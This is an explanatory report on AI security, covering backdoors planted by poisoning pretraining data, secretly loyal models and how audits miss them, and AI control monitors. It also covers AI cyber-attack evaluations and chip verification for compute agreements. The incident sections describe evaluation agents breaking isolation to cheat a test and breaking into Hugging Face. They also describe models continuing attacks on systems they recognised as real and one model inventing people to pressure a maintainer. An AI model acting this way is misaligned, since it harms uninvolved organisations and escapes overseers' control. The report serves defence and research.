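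A more harmful backdoor can survive clean training, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, for a trigger that occurs in ordinary text and for a rare string that the attacker would have to plant:

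| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures don't show how often a single attempt works. If each attempt had an 8% chance of success, at least one of 32 independent attempts would succeed about 93% of the time. But an attacker whose trigger reaches thousands of users needs only a few successes.

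Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and almost never ran the attacker's command without the trigger.

Poisoning 0.1% of the data meant 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. The largest model still obeyed the trigger occasionally when the share fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. If the amount needed for a harmful backdoor also stays roughly constant as models grow, an outsider could plausibly poison a frontier model. If it instead grows in proportion to the training data, poisoning 0.1% of a 100-trillion-token dataset would take 100 billion tokens, which would be very hard to plant unnoticed. Neither experiment shows which is true, because both used models far smaller than frontier models.

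### Four defences and what each would miss

*AI Integrity* recommends combining four defences, all of which it considers underdeveloped:

| Defence | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | Unauthorised changes to data, code or weights | Poison already present in public text, and changes by people entitled to make them |
| Data auditing | Openly malicious examples and data from suspicious sources | Poison that looks harmless |
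| Model auditing | Sabotage, general bias and some backdoors | Behaviour that appears only in situations nobody tests |
| AI control | Harmful actions while the model is in use, whatever their cause | Harm too subtle to notice, and tampering with the monitor |

Infrastructure security uses many of the same access controls and insider programmes that protect weights from theft. It also has to protect the filters that screen training data, because an attacker who knows how they work can write text that gets past them. *AI Integrity* suggests dividing work on the filters among several teams and regularly slipping known malicious samples into the data they screen. If a filter stops catching the samples, someone may have tampered with it.

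#### Checking the data

A filter has to be extremely accurate to stop poisoning. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model and the filter removes 99.9% of them, the attacker can publish 250,000 and expect about 250 to get through. At the average length in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the 250,000 documents would contain 420 million tokens, or about 0.0004% of a 100-trillion-token collection. A stricter filter would also discard more harmless text, and if it wrongly rejected 1%, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

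Filters do better when the poison makes up a larger share of a smaller dataset, as it might in post-training. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to be secretly loyal to a politician, then asked another AI model to look for the poisoned training conversations. It rated 100 random conversations from each dataset by how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

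Lamerton and Roger point out that one correct warning is enough to start an investigation. But in the most diluted dataset, the monitor also gave its highest rating to two of about 97 clean conversations. At that rate, it would raise roughly 20,000 false alarms per million documents. The counts are too small to give a reliable rate, but the method seems better suited to post-training data than to the whole web.

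Some poisoned data contains nothing a reader could recognise as malicious. In one experiment, researchers prompted a model to like owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to like owls. This works only if both models come from the same base model, so developers should be especially careful with training data that their own models have written. In another experiment, called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked.

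#### Questioning or examining the model

An auditor can question a model from outside or examine its weights and internal activity. Lamerton and Roger tested the first approach on their loyal models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user already held extreme views that would help the politician, the models were meant to encourage the user to act on them. They did so in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions and hardly ever in similar ones that lacked one of them.

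The auditors questioned each model with five techniques and collected 30 answers per technique. When they didn't know the politician's name, they never exposed the loyalty, even if they knew what kind of conversation activated it. Once they knew the name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter model. An auditor needs only one clear example, so a low rate can be enough. If each answer has a 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 independent answers will include at least one example 96% of the time.

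Auditors could therefore try a list of likely names. Banerjee's follow-up post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, estimates that about 25 people deserve high priority, mainly senior officials and company executives. Adding everyone with access to training at the leading developers raises the number to between 500 and 2,000. At 150 answers per name, the short list would take 3,750 answers and the longest 300,000, which a frontier developer could easily generate. However, none of the five techniques detected the loyalty in a model trained on the most diluted data, even when the auditors knew the name, so finding nothing would not rule out a loyalty.

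Access to a model's internals helps auditors find hidden tampering. FAI's *Secret loyalties in government AI* describes an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only if they had the model's weights and training data. The team that could only query the model failed. Most outside auditors can also only query the model, so customers who want a meaningful audit need to negotiate deeper access for them.

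Even with this access, detection is unreliable. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested three ways to catch lies by eight models with hidden goals. Two methods read the model's internal activity and the third relied on the model's own report. When set to wrongly flag 2% of honest answers, the methods typically caught 43%, 40% and 39% of lies. Results like these may not carry over to a real attack. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models built for such research may have learned only which answer to give to which question, and so have no hidden belief for a detector to find.

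#### Limiting what a suspect model can do

AI control means monitoring a model in use and restricting what it can do, in case the other defences have failed. The monitor is often a model too, and an attacker with access to training could tamper with both. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful content. *AI Integrity* suggests that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. This helps unless the same attacker has compromised all of them, or one developer's model is so much more capable that the others can't judge its work.

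### An example: a record of how a model was made

Suppose a government department wants a developer to show which data, code and people produced a set of weights. The developer could keep a record like this:

1. **Data.** It notes where and when it obtained each file and which model wrote any synthetic text. It also stores a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents.
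2. **Code.** It records hashes of the filtering and training software, along with the settings and random seeds.
3. **Training.** It saves snapshots of the weights at regular intervals and lists the data used between them.
4. **People.** Two people sign every change to the data or code, and two sign the decision to release the model.
5. **Use.** Servers regularly compute a hash of the weights they are running and compare it with the approved one.

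Each entry also includes a hash of the previous entry, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without changing all the later ones. If an attacker replaces the released weights, or an engineer adds examples to an approved dataset, the new hash won't match the recorded one.

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and training has 100,000 steps, saving the weights after every step would require 200,000 terabytes of storage, while saving 100 snapshots would require only 200. The developer could still store a 32-byte hash for every step, about 3 megabytes in all, but a hash can't be turned back into weights.

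Someone can tamper with a model between snapshots without invalidating the recorded hashes. If they secretly train it on extra data between snapshots 56 and 57, the record will contain a valid hash of the altered snapshot 57, and every later hash will match its snapshot too. To catch this, an auditor has to start from snapshot 56, repeat the recorded training and compare the result with snapshot 57. Repeating one interval takes about 1% of the computation used in the original training run. An auditor who checks ten intervals at random has only a 10% chance of including the altered one.

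Large training runs are not perfectly repeatable, so an auditor who repeats one has to allow for small differences in the result. An attacker might hide a change among those differences. *AI Integrity* therefore calls for research on training methods that give the same result every time.

Even a perfect record of training can't prove that the model is safe. If the developer collected a poisoned web page in good faith, the page will have a valid entry and a matching hash. A signature shows whose key was used to approve a change, but not whether a thief was using the key or whether its owner was working for someone else. Executives who control the record could also order staff to falsify it from the start. If an outside body received each hash during training, later changes to the record would be detectable, but the body couldn't tell whether the original entries were true.

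A record is still very useful once someone suspects an attack, because investigators who find a poisoned source can identify every model trained on it and the last snapshot made before its use. Banerjee also suggests running all the training data through the finished model and watching for dangerous behaviour, which could expose a backdoor and its trigger. This works only if nobody has removed the poisoned examples since training, so the storage has to be tamper-proof. The check would be expensive, and it would miss a trigger that never appears in the data. Researchers have shown that a model can generalise from harmless examples to a trigger it has never seen.

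### Whether present models could act on a hidden loyalty

*AI Integrity* partly accepts the objection that today's models are too unreliable to work secretly for anyone. It says they lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to scheme for an attacker, but it expects this to change in the near future.

Lamerton and Roger's later experiment weakens the objection for narrow loyalties but supports it for broader ones. Their models followed the planted loyalty in most of the test conversations. The rate fell to 40–50% in conversations run by an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the activating condition. For models trained on diluted data, it was at most 3% across all the automated audits. Teaching the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, whereas a similar model learned a simple backdoor completely from fewer than 900 examples. None of the models had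 to plan over a long period or decide for itself how to help the politician.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets three conditions for a catastrophic secret loyalty. The attacker must be able to instil the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough ability and access to do great harm. Banerjee thinks developers' models already meet the first condition or soon will, and is least certain about the second. Models would meet the third once they can train their own successors, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on without further help from the attacker.

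Until then, the loyalty also has to survive any further training. Banerjee argues that an attacker would have to make the model resist correction, and would probably need an automated AI researcher to do the technical work. If so, developers should monitor the instructions their staff give such systems, which are easier to check than the work of a highly capable AI, though an attacker who controls the logs could delete the record.

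The objection is therefore a good reason to spend less on finding elaborate loyalties in today's models than on stopping simple backdoors, which already work. But it does little to justify delaying record-keeping. Without records, a developer can't later reconstruct who changed a dataset or what the original contained, and today's models may write the training data for more capable ones.

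## Defending against attacks carried out by AI systems

A model can do damage even if nobody has tampered with it. AI systems are rapidly getting better at breaking into computers. Security teams therefore have to consider both that a developer's own models may attack systems they have no permission to use and that outsiders may use AI to attack software that other people rely on.

### How well AI systems attack networks

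Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A newer version of the same model did better a month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and in December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for a much harder range:

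| Range | What it simulates | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | The same | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | The same | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network that controls industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | None |
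| Cooling Tower | The same | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company with strong security controls | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | The same | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Zero Energy has no planted route for an attacker to find. The models started without an account on the company's research network and had to get an administrator's password data from it. AISI spent five months building the range, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved the range the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

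AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. But the network was easier to attack than it should have been, because nobody was responding to alarms, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected machines too easily. The test therefore gives little indication of how the models would do against a company with a capable security team.

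Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on real, current software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular sells such tests to developers, but its results match AISI's in the direction and size of the change.

AISI also estimates how fast models' hacking skills are growing by giving them shorter hacking tasks. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, then finds the length a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

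These estimates are rough. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure how far ahead those models are. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used a similar method with ten security professionals and a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's estimate of a 5.7-month doubling time since 2024. Both groups think the pace has increased.

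### Planning for attackers who have AI

Even the attack on Zero Energy costs $168, which an amateur can afford, yet many security plans assume that only a state has enough skilled people to carry out a long attack on a well-defended network. Amateurs cannot yet get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but this may not hold them back for long, because the open-weight model Kimi K3 has already completed The Last Ones.

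OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. Attackers using AI can also make many more attempts. At $168 per run, a criminal syndicate with a $1 million budget could pay for nearly 6,000 runs. Most might fail against real defenders, but the syndicate wouldn't need a skilled hacker for each run.

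AI does not give criminals the other advantages that states have, such as trained spies to place in a company, access to a chip factory or the power to intercept communications. A developer should therefore bring forward the network defences it had planned only for state attackers, but it has less reason to hurry with measures such as vetting investors, which counter powers that few groups besides states have.

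### How OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test began with an evaluation called ExploitGym. In each task, a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they got online, exchanged messages through an internal service and looked for answers on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

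The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents already had the hidden answer but reasoned that the grading software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

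Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

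Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, the security team repaired the damaged service, and testing resumed on 7 July. The managers overseeing the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

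### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models broke into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. All six used a test environment run by Irregular. The prompt told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

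In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real one. The model took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on even after its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the system as real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

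Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' reasoning, which explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case of unauthorised access.

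AISI also had an incident, after deliberately giving the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unauthorised actions, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, partly because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

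### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both moved staff, tightened their tests and paused some training:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Moved people to security, safety and alignment, and set clearer rules on who can stop a test | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, in an effort that began in April |
| Testing | Put risky code behind two separate layers of network isolation, and required monitoring of the most capable models' reasoning | Built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, and asked outside testers to seal and check their environments |
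| Training | Paused training of models meant for release, and began rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken | Paused higher-risk training for several weeks, and tightened its review of tasks on which models can cheat |

Some of these changes are simple. Anthropic now asks testers to check that every task can be solved, because agents that get stuck on a task tend to look for other ways to complete it. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the model discovers that it does have access.

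OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, an alert like the one on 27 June might have ended the test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim is weaker evidence, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, and the next one may look different.

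Anthropic has experimental evidence for its changes to training. It deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other systems. It behaved worse than the same model before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. But removing such tasks is a large job. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks in April, it found problems with more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings.

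AISI paused its riskiest tests, added live monitoring and restricted internet access. It was resuming most of its testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Treating a model as an insider

OpenAI's agents started on the company's own machines with a working login, as an employee would. Defences against outsiders do little to stop an attacker who already has access, so security teams treat such a model as an insider threat. Some of the usual remedies don't work on a model, because a company can't deter it with the threat of prosecution, and if one copy has a dangerous tendency, the others probably share it. But a company can record everything a model does and shut it down at any time, which it can't do with staff.

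Isolation limits how much damage an agent can do after something has gone wrong. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet, but they could still reach a shared internal service that was connected to it. A developer therefore has to check what each connected service can reach, as well as removing the agent's own connection. Anthropic now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, so staff have to justify each exception.

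Many of OpenAI's research jobs also used the same login for that service. A shared login makes it hard to tell which agent did what, and the company can't cancel it for one agent without cutting off the rest. If each job has its own login, with an expiry date and only the permissions it needs, a stolen login is much less useful. OpenAI has removed the shared login. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

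Logs only help if somebody acts on them. AISI noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began, and stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI first saw its agents' messages almost eight weeks before it discovered that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusions.

Staff may ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand would raise about 141 false alarms. Staff could investigate that many over several months, but probably not if each alarm had to stop a test within half an hour.

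These measures also make tests less realistic. A model without internet access can't look up tools as a real attacker would, so the test may understate the model's abilities. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. That seems a reasonable compromise, since the people an agent might attack haven't agreed to take part.

### Using AI to find and repair flaws

The skills that let a model break into a network can also help the network's owner find the weaknesses first. Anthropic announced the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes the project as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI labs and companies.

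Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has since fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware welcomes this but notes that other models might have found them too. Unauthorised users also got around the restriction on Mythos, after a chain of breaches at companies that supplied software tools. A limited release therefore depends on the security of every partner and supplier with access to the model.

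In a smaller example from AISI, several models searched a shared computing system for weaknesses, and one found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data. The attack combined five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The search cost less than £150, which even a small organisation could afford, though someone still has to understand the result and repair the system.

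Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts Anthropic's claims about Mythos. She points out that the company did not compare Mythos with existing automated tools or say how many of the flaws it reported were false. False reports can use up most of the time a tool appears to save. Suppose a model reports 1,000 flaws, 200 of them are real, and an engineer needs two hours to check each report. The team then spends 2,000 hours checking reports, or ten hours for each real flaw, not counting the time needed for repairs.

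### Rewriting code and applying fixes

Developers can remove a whole class of security flaws by rewriting software in a memory-safe language, rather than fixing the flaws one at a time. Older languages such as C let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, which an attacker may be able to use to steal data or take control. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. Rewriting a large program by hand takes years, but AI systems that can translate code could make it practical.

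The translation still needs careful checking. In a program as long as the Linux kernel, one new mistake per 10,000 lines would add more than 2,000 mistakes. Memory-safe languages also don't protect against weak passwords, exposed credentials or badly configured servers. At Hugging Face, the agents used one flaw that a memory-safe language would normally prevent, which let them read a small amount of memory they should not have seen. They did more damage with exposed credentials and a different kind of flaw that let them run commands.

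Finding flaws faster makes users safer only once they install the fixes, and before that someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and test that it doesn't break anything else. If a model finds 500 flaws a month in a product and the product's maker can fix 200, the backlog grows by 300 a month, and anyone who steals the list of unfixed flaws learns where to attack. Even a frontier developer can fall behind. During the July incident, agents got further into OpenAI's systems by using a Linux flaw that was already public.

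Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December tests by telling organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists its other advice, which includes taking systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. A software company with automatic updates may be able to meet that deadline, but a hospital that has to test each update on medical equipment probably can't, and it may not be able to take the equipment offline either.

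A funder could do more good by paying for repairs than by paying for another tool that finds flaws. Volunteers maintain many widely used open-source programs and have little time to check large numbers of flaw reports. Money for maintainers, testing and faster updates would help them use the tools that already exist.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

People who expect AI to favour defenders point out that a software maker has the source code and can search it for flaws before release. An attacker often has neither advantage. The maker may also get early access to the best models, and AISI puts open-weight models four to seven months behind those. If an attacker later searches with the same model, the maker will already have fixed many of the flaws it would have found.

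One argument that AI favours attackers is that they need only one way in. A defender who repairs 95 of 100 flaws still leaves five that a newer model may find. Unlike defenders, attackers don't have to check that their changes keep a business running. They also lose little when an attempt fails, and can choose victims who are slow to update their software. According to The Jakarta Post, AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These attacks show that attackers are using AI, but not that they are gaining on defenders, because failed attacks rarely make the news.

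Which organisations benefit from AI probably depends more on how quickly they can repair their systems than on who has the better model. AI should help the makers of browsers and phones, which have large security teams and can update most users' devices automatically. Factories, hospitals and small companies with old equipment are likely to become less safe for at least the next few years. AI developers have skilled staff and early access to the best models, but they change their systems constantly, and OpenAI warns that such changes often create new security gaps by accident. These developers need to keep testing their defences, because a single audit will soon be out of date.

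Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which warn about attacks by AI and also sell the models they recommend for defence. They gain customers if people believe that the danger is great and that their models can reduce it. Khlaaf argues that Anthropic's limited release also made its claims harder for independent experts to check. The companies' accounts of their own incidents are more credible, because those disclosures embarrassed them and named organisations that could contradict them. OpenAI, for example, named Hugging Face. To judge the benefits of AI-assisted repair, funders should look for independent studies that compare models with older tools, count false reports and measure how long users take to install the fixes.

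## Securing chips so that agreements on AI can be checked

Better defences at one company do not stop governments from racing to build more capable AI. Governments could agree to limit the size of training runs, but each would need a way to check that the others were complying. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors need evidence from the chips or from close by.

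Collecting evidence that a state has kept to an agreed limit is a computer security problem because the state controls the hardware. Unusually, the security has to protect a small part of the computer from its owner, who can open the machine, practise attacks on identical ones and order staff to help. Inspectors with too much access could also steal model weights, so a good check reveals little beyond whether the state kept to the limit.

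Longview Philanthropy divides potential rule-breakers into three kinds. An ordinary company does not usually look for ways to cheat, and inspectors can check it without special hardware. A hostile state that doesn't care who finds out can probably defeat any device in its possession. Technology helps most against the third kind, a state that would cheat only if it expected not to be caught. A device that makes discovery likely may deter such a state, even if the state's engineers could eventually defeat it.

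### Four ways to check a chip

| Mechanism | What it can show | What inspectors have to trust | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity and location | Which chip replied, and how far away it could be | The chipmaker's keys | Someone copies a key, or the owner keeps the chip offline |
| Signed records of work | How much computing a chip did, or which training steps it carried out | The chip's counters and firmware | Someone alters the firmware, or the owner describes the work misleadingly |
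| Housings that show tampering | Whether anyone has opened the hardware since the last visit | The maker of the housing | Someone forges a seal or passes off tampering as a repair |
| Outside measurement of power or network use | Roughly how much hardware is running, and whether the chips are working together | The sensors and the people who read them | Other heavy computing looks similar, or the owner disguises the pattern |

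To check a chip's identity, a server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and the server verifies the signature. The reply time also limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A signal can travel at most 600 kilometres in 2 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 300 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

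The simplest record of a chip's work is a count of the operations it has performed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has such counters. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. A stronger design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), adds a separate processor in a sealed housing that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. Under another proposal, chips would regularly record a hash, or short fingerprint, of the model they are training. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training and compare the results, preferably on computers that both governments trust.

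A sealed housing can contain a fine mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it. The device can then erase its secret keys or leave a mark for inspectors to find. A state that wanted to use many chips secretly would have to defeat many housings. If each attempt had an independent 1% risk of discovery, the chance of tampering with 1,000 housings unnoticed would be about 0.004%. This estimate would not hold if one flaw affected every housing, because the attempts would no longer be independent. The chips also need cooling and failed parts need replacing, so designers must decide whether to seal a single chip, a tray or a whole rack.

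Outside measurements don't depend on a chip reporting its own activity accurately. Ansari reports that software distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power and network traffic. That result came from cooperative data centres, and nobody had systematically tested the method on owners trying to disguise their work. Heavy data traffic between chips is also becoming a less dependable sign of large-scale training. Chips that train a large model together normally exchange a great deal of data, but start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

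### An example: checking one data centre

Suppose two governments ban training runs above 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed agreements with strict limits between 10^24 and 10^27. In this example, one government declares a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and inspectors visit every 90 days.

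The inspectors count the chips and check their identities against the manufacturer's records. They also look at the electricity supply, because 10,000 chips comparable to the H100 draw about 10 megawatts. If the site draws 15 megawatts, they have reason to look for more chips.

They then work out how much computing the declared chips could have done since the last visit:

10,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations a second × 86,400 seconds a day × 90 days ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

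This is about three times the limit, so the centre could reach the limit in 29 days at full speed. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there are. If reliable records show that 80% of the computing went to answering customers, the unexplained 20% comes to 6.2 × 10^24 operations, too few for a prohibited run. To rule out such a run, the records would have to account for at least 68% of the centre's capacity.

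However, the owner could save a partly trained model and continue training it after the inspectors leave. If a fifth of the computing always goes unexplained, a secret run could pass the limit after 145 days. The inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained computing across visits.

Undeclared chips could make the result meaningless. If the government also had 1,000 hidden chips and moved the model between the two sites, it could reach the limit in 96 days instead of 145. With 10,000 hidden chips, it could do so in 29 days without using the declared centre at all, and every record there would be true. The table shows how long hidden chips would need on their own under three of the proposed limits:

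| Hidden chips | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

How well an agreement can be enforced depends heavily on where it sets the limit, because small sites are harder to find than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most sites with 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding them, since they need unusually large cooling equipment. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that even after investigators had traced most of the world's AI chips to their owners, about a million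 would remain unaccounted for.

A limit of 10^27 operations would therefore be much easier to enforce than one of 10^24, but it may not stay strict enough. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 1.25 × 10^24 in two years. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and smaller hidden sites would then be enough to break it. Securing the declared chips can't solve this problem, so inspectors would also need sales records, whistleblowers and a register that tracks each new chip from the factory. A register is feasible today because few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

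### What exists so far

Longview's call for proposals, which closed in June 2025, gave three reasons for funding this work. Secure chips could help prevent misuse of AI, protect model weights from theft, and let the United States and China verify an agreement to avoid an arms race. Longview preferred mechanisms that owners could add to existing chips or install as firmware updates, because new hardware takes longer to design. It also wanted people to search current chips for flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture.

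Location checks are closest to wide use. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* describes a demonstration of software that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from signal delays. The resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. In late November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it.

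According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. This coverage shows that customers can install the software, but not whether it would catch a smuggler. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that cryptographic checks work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or exactly how it will establish locations during audits.

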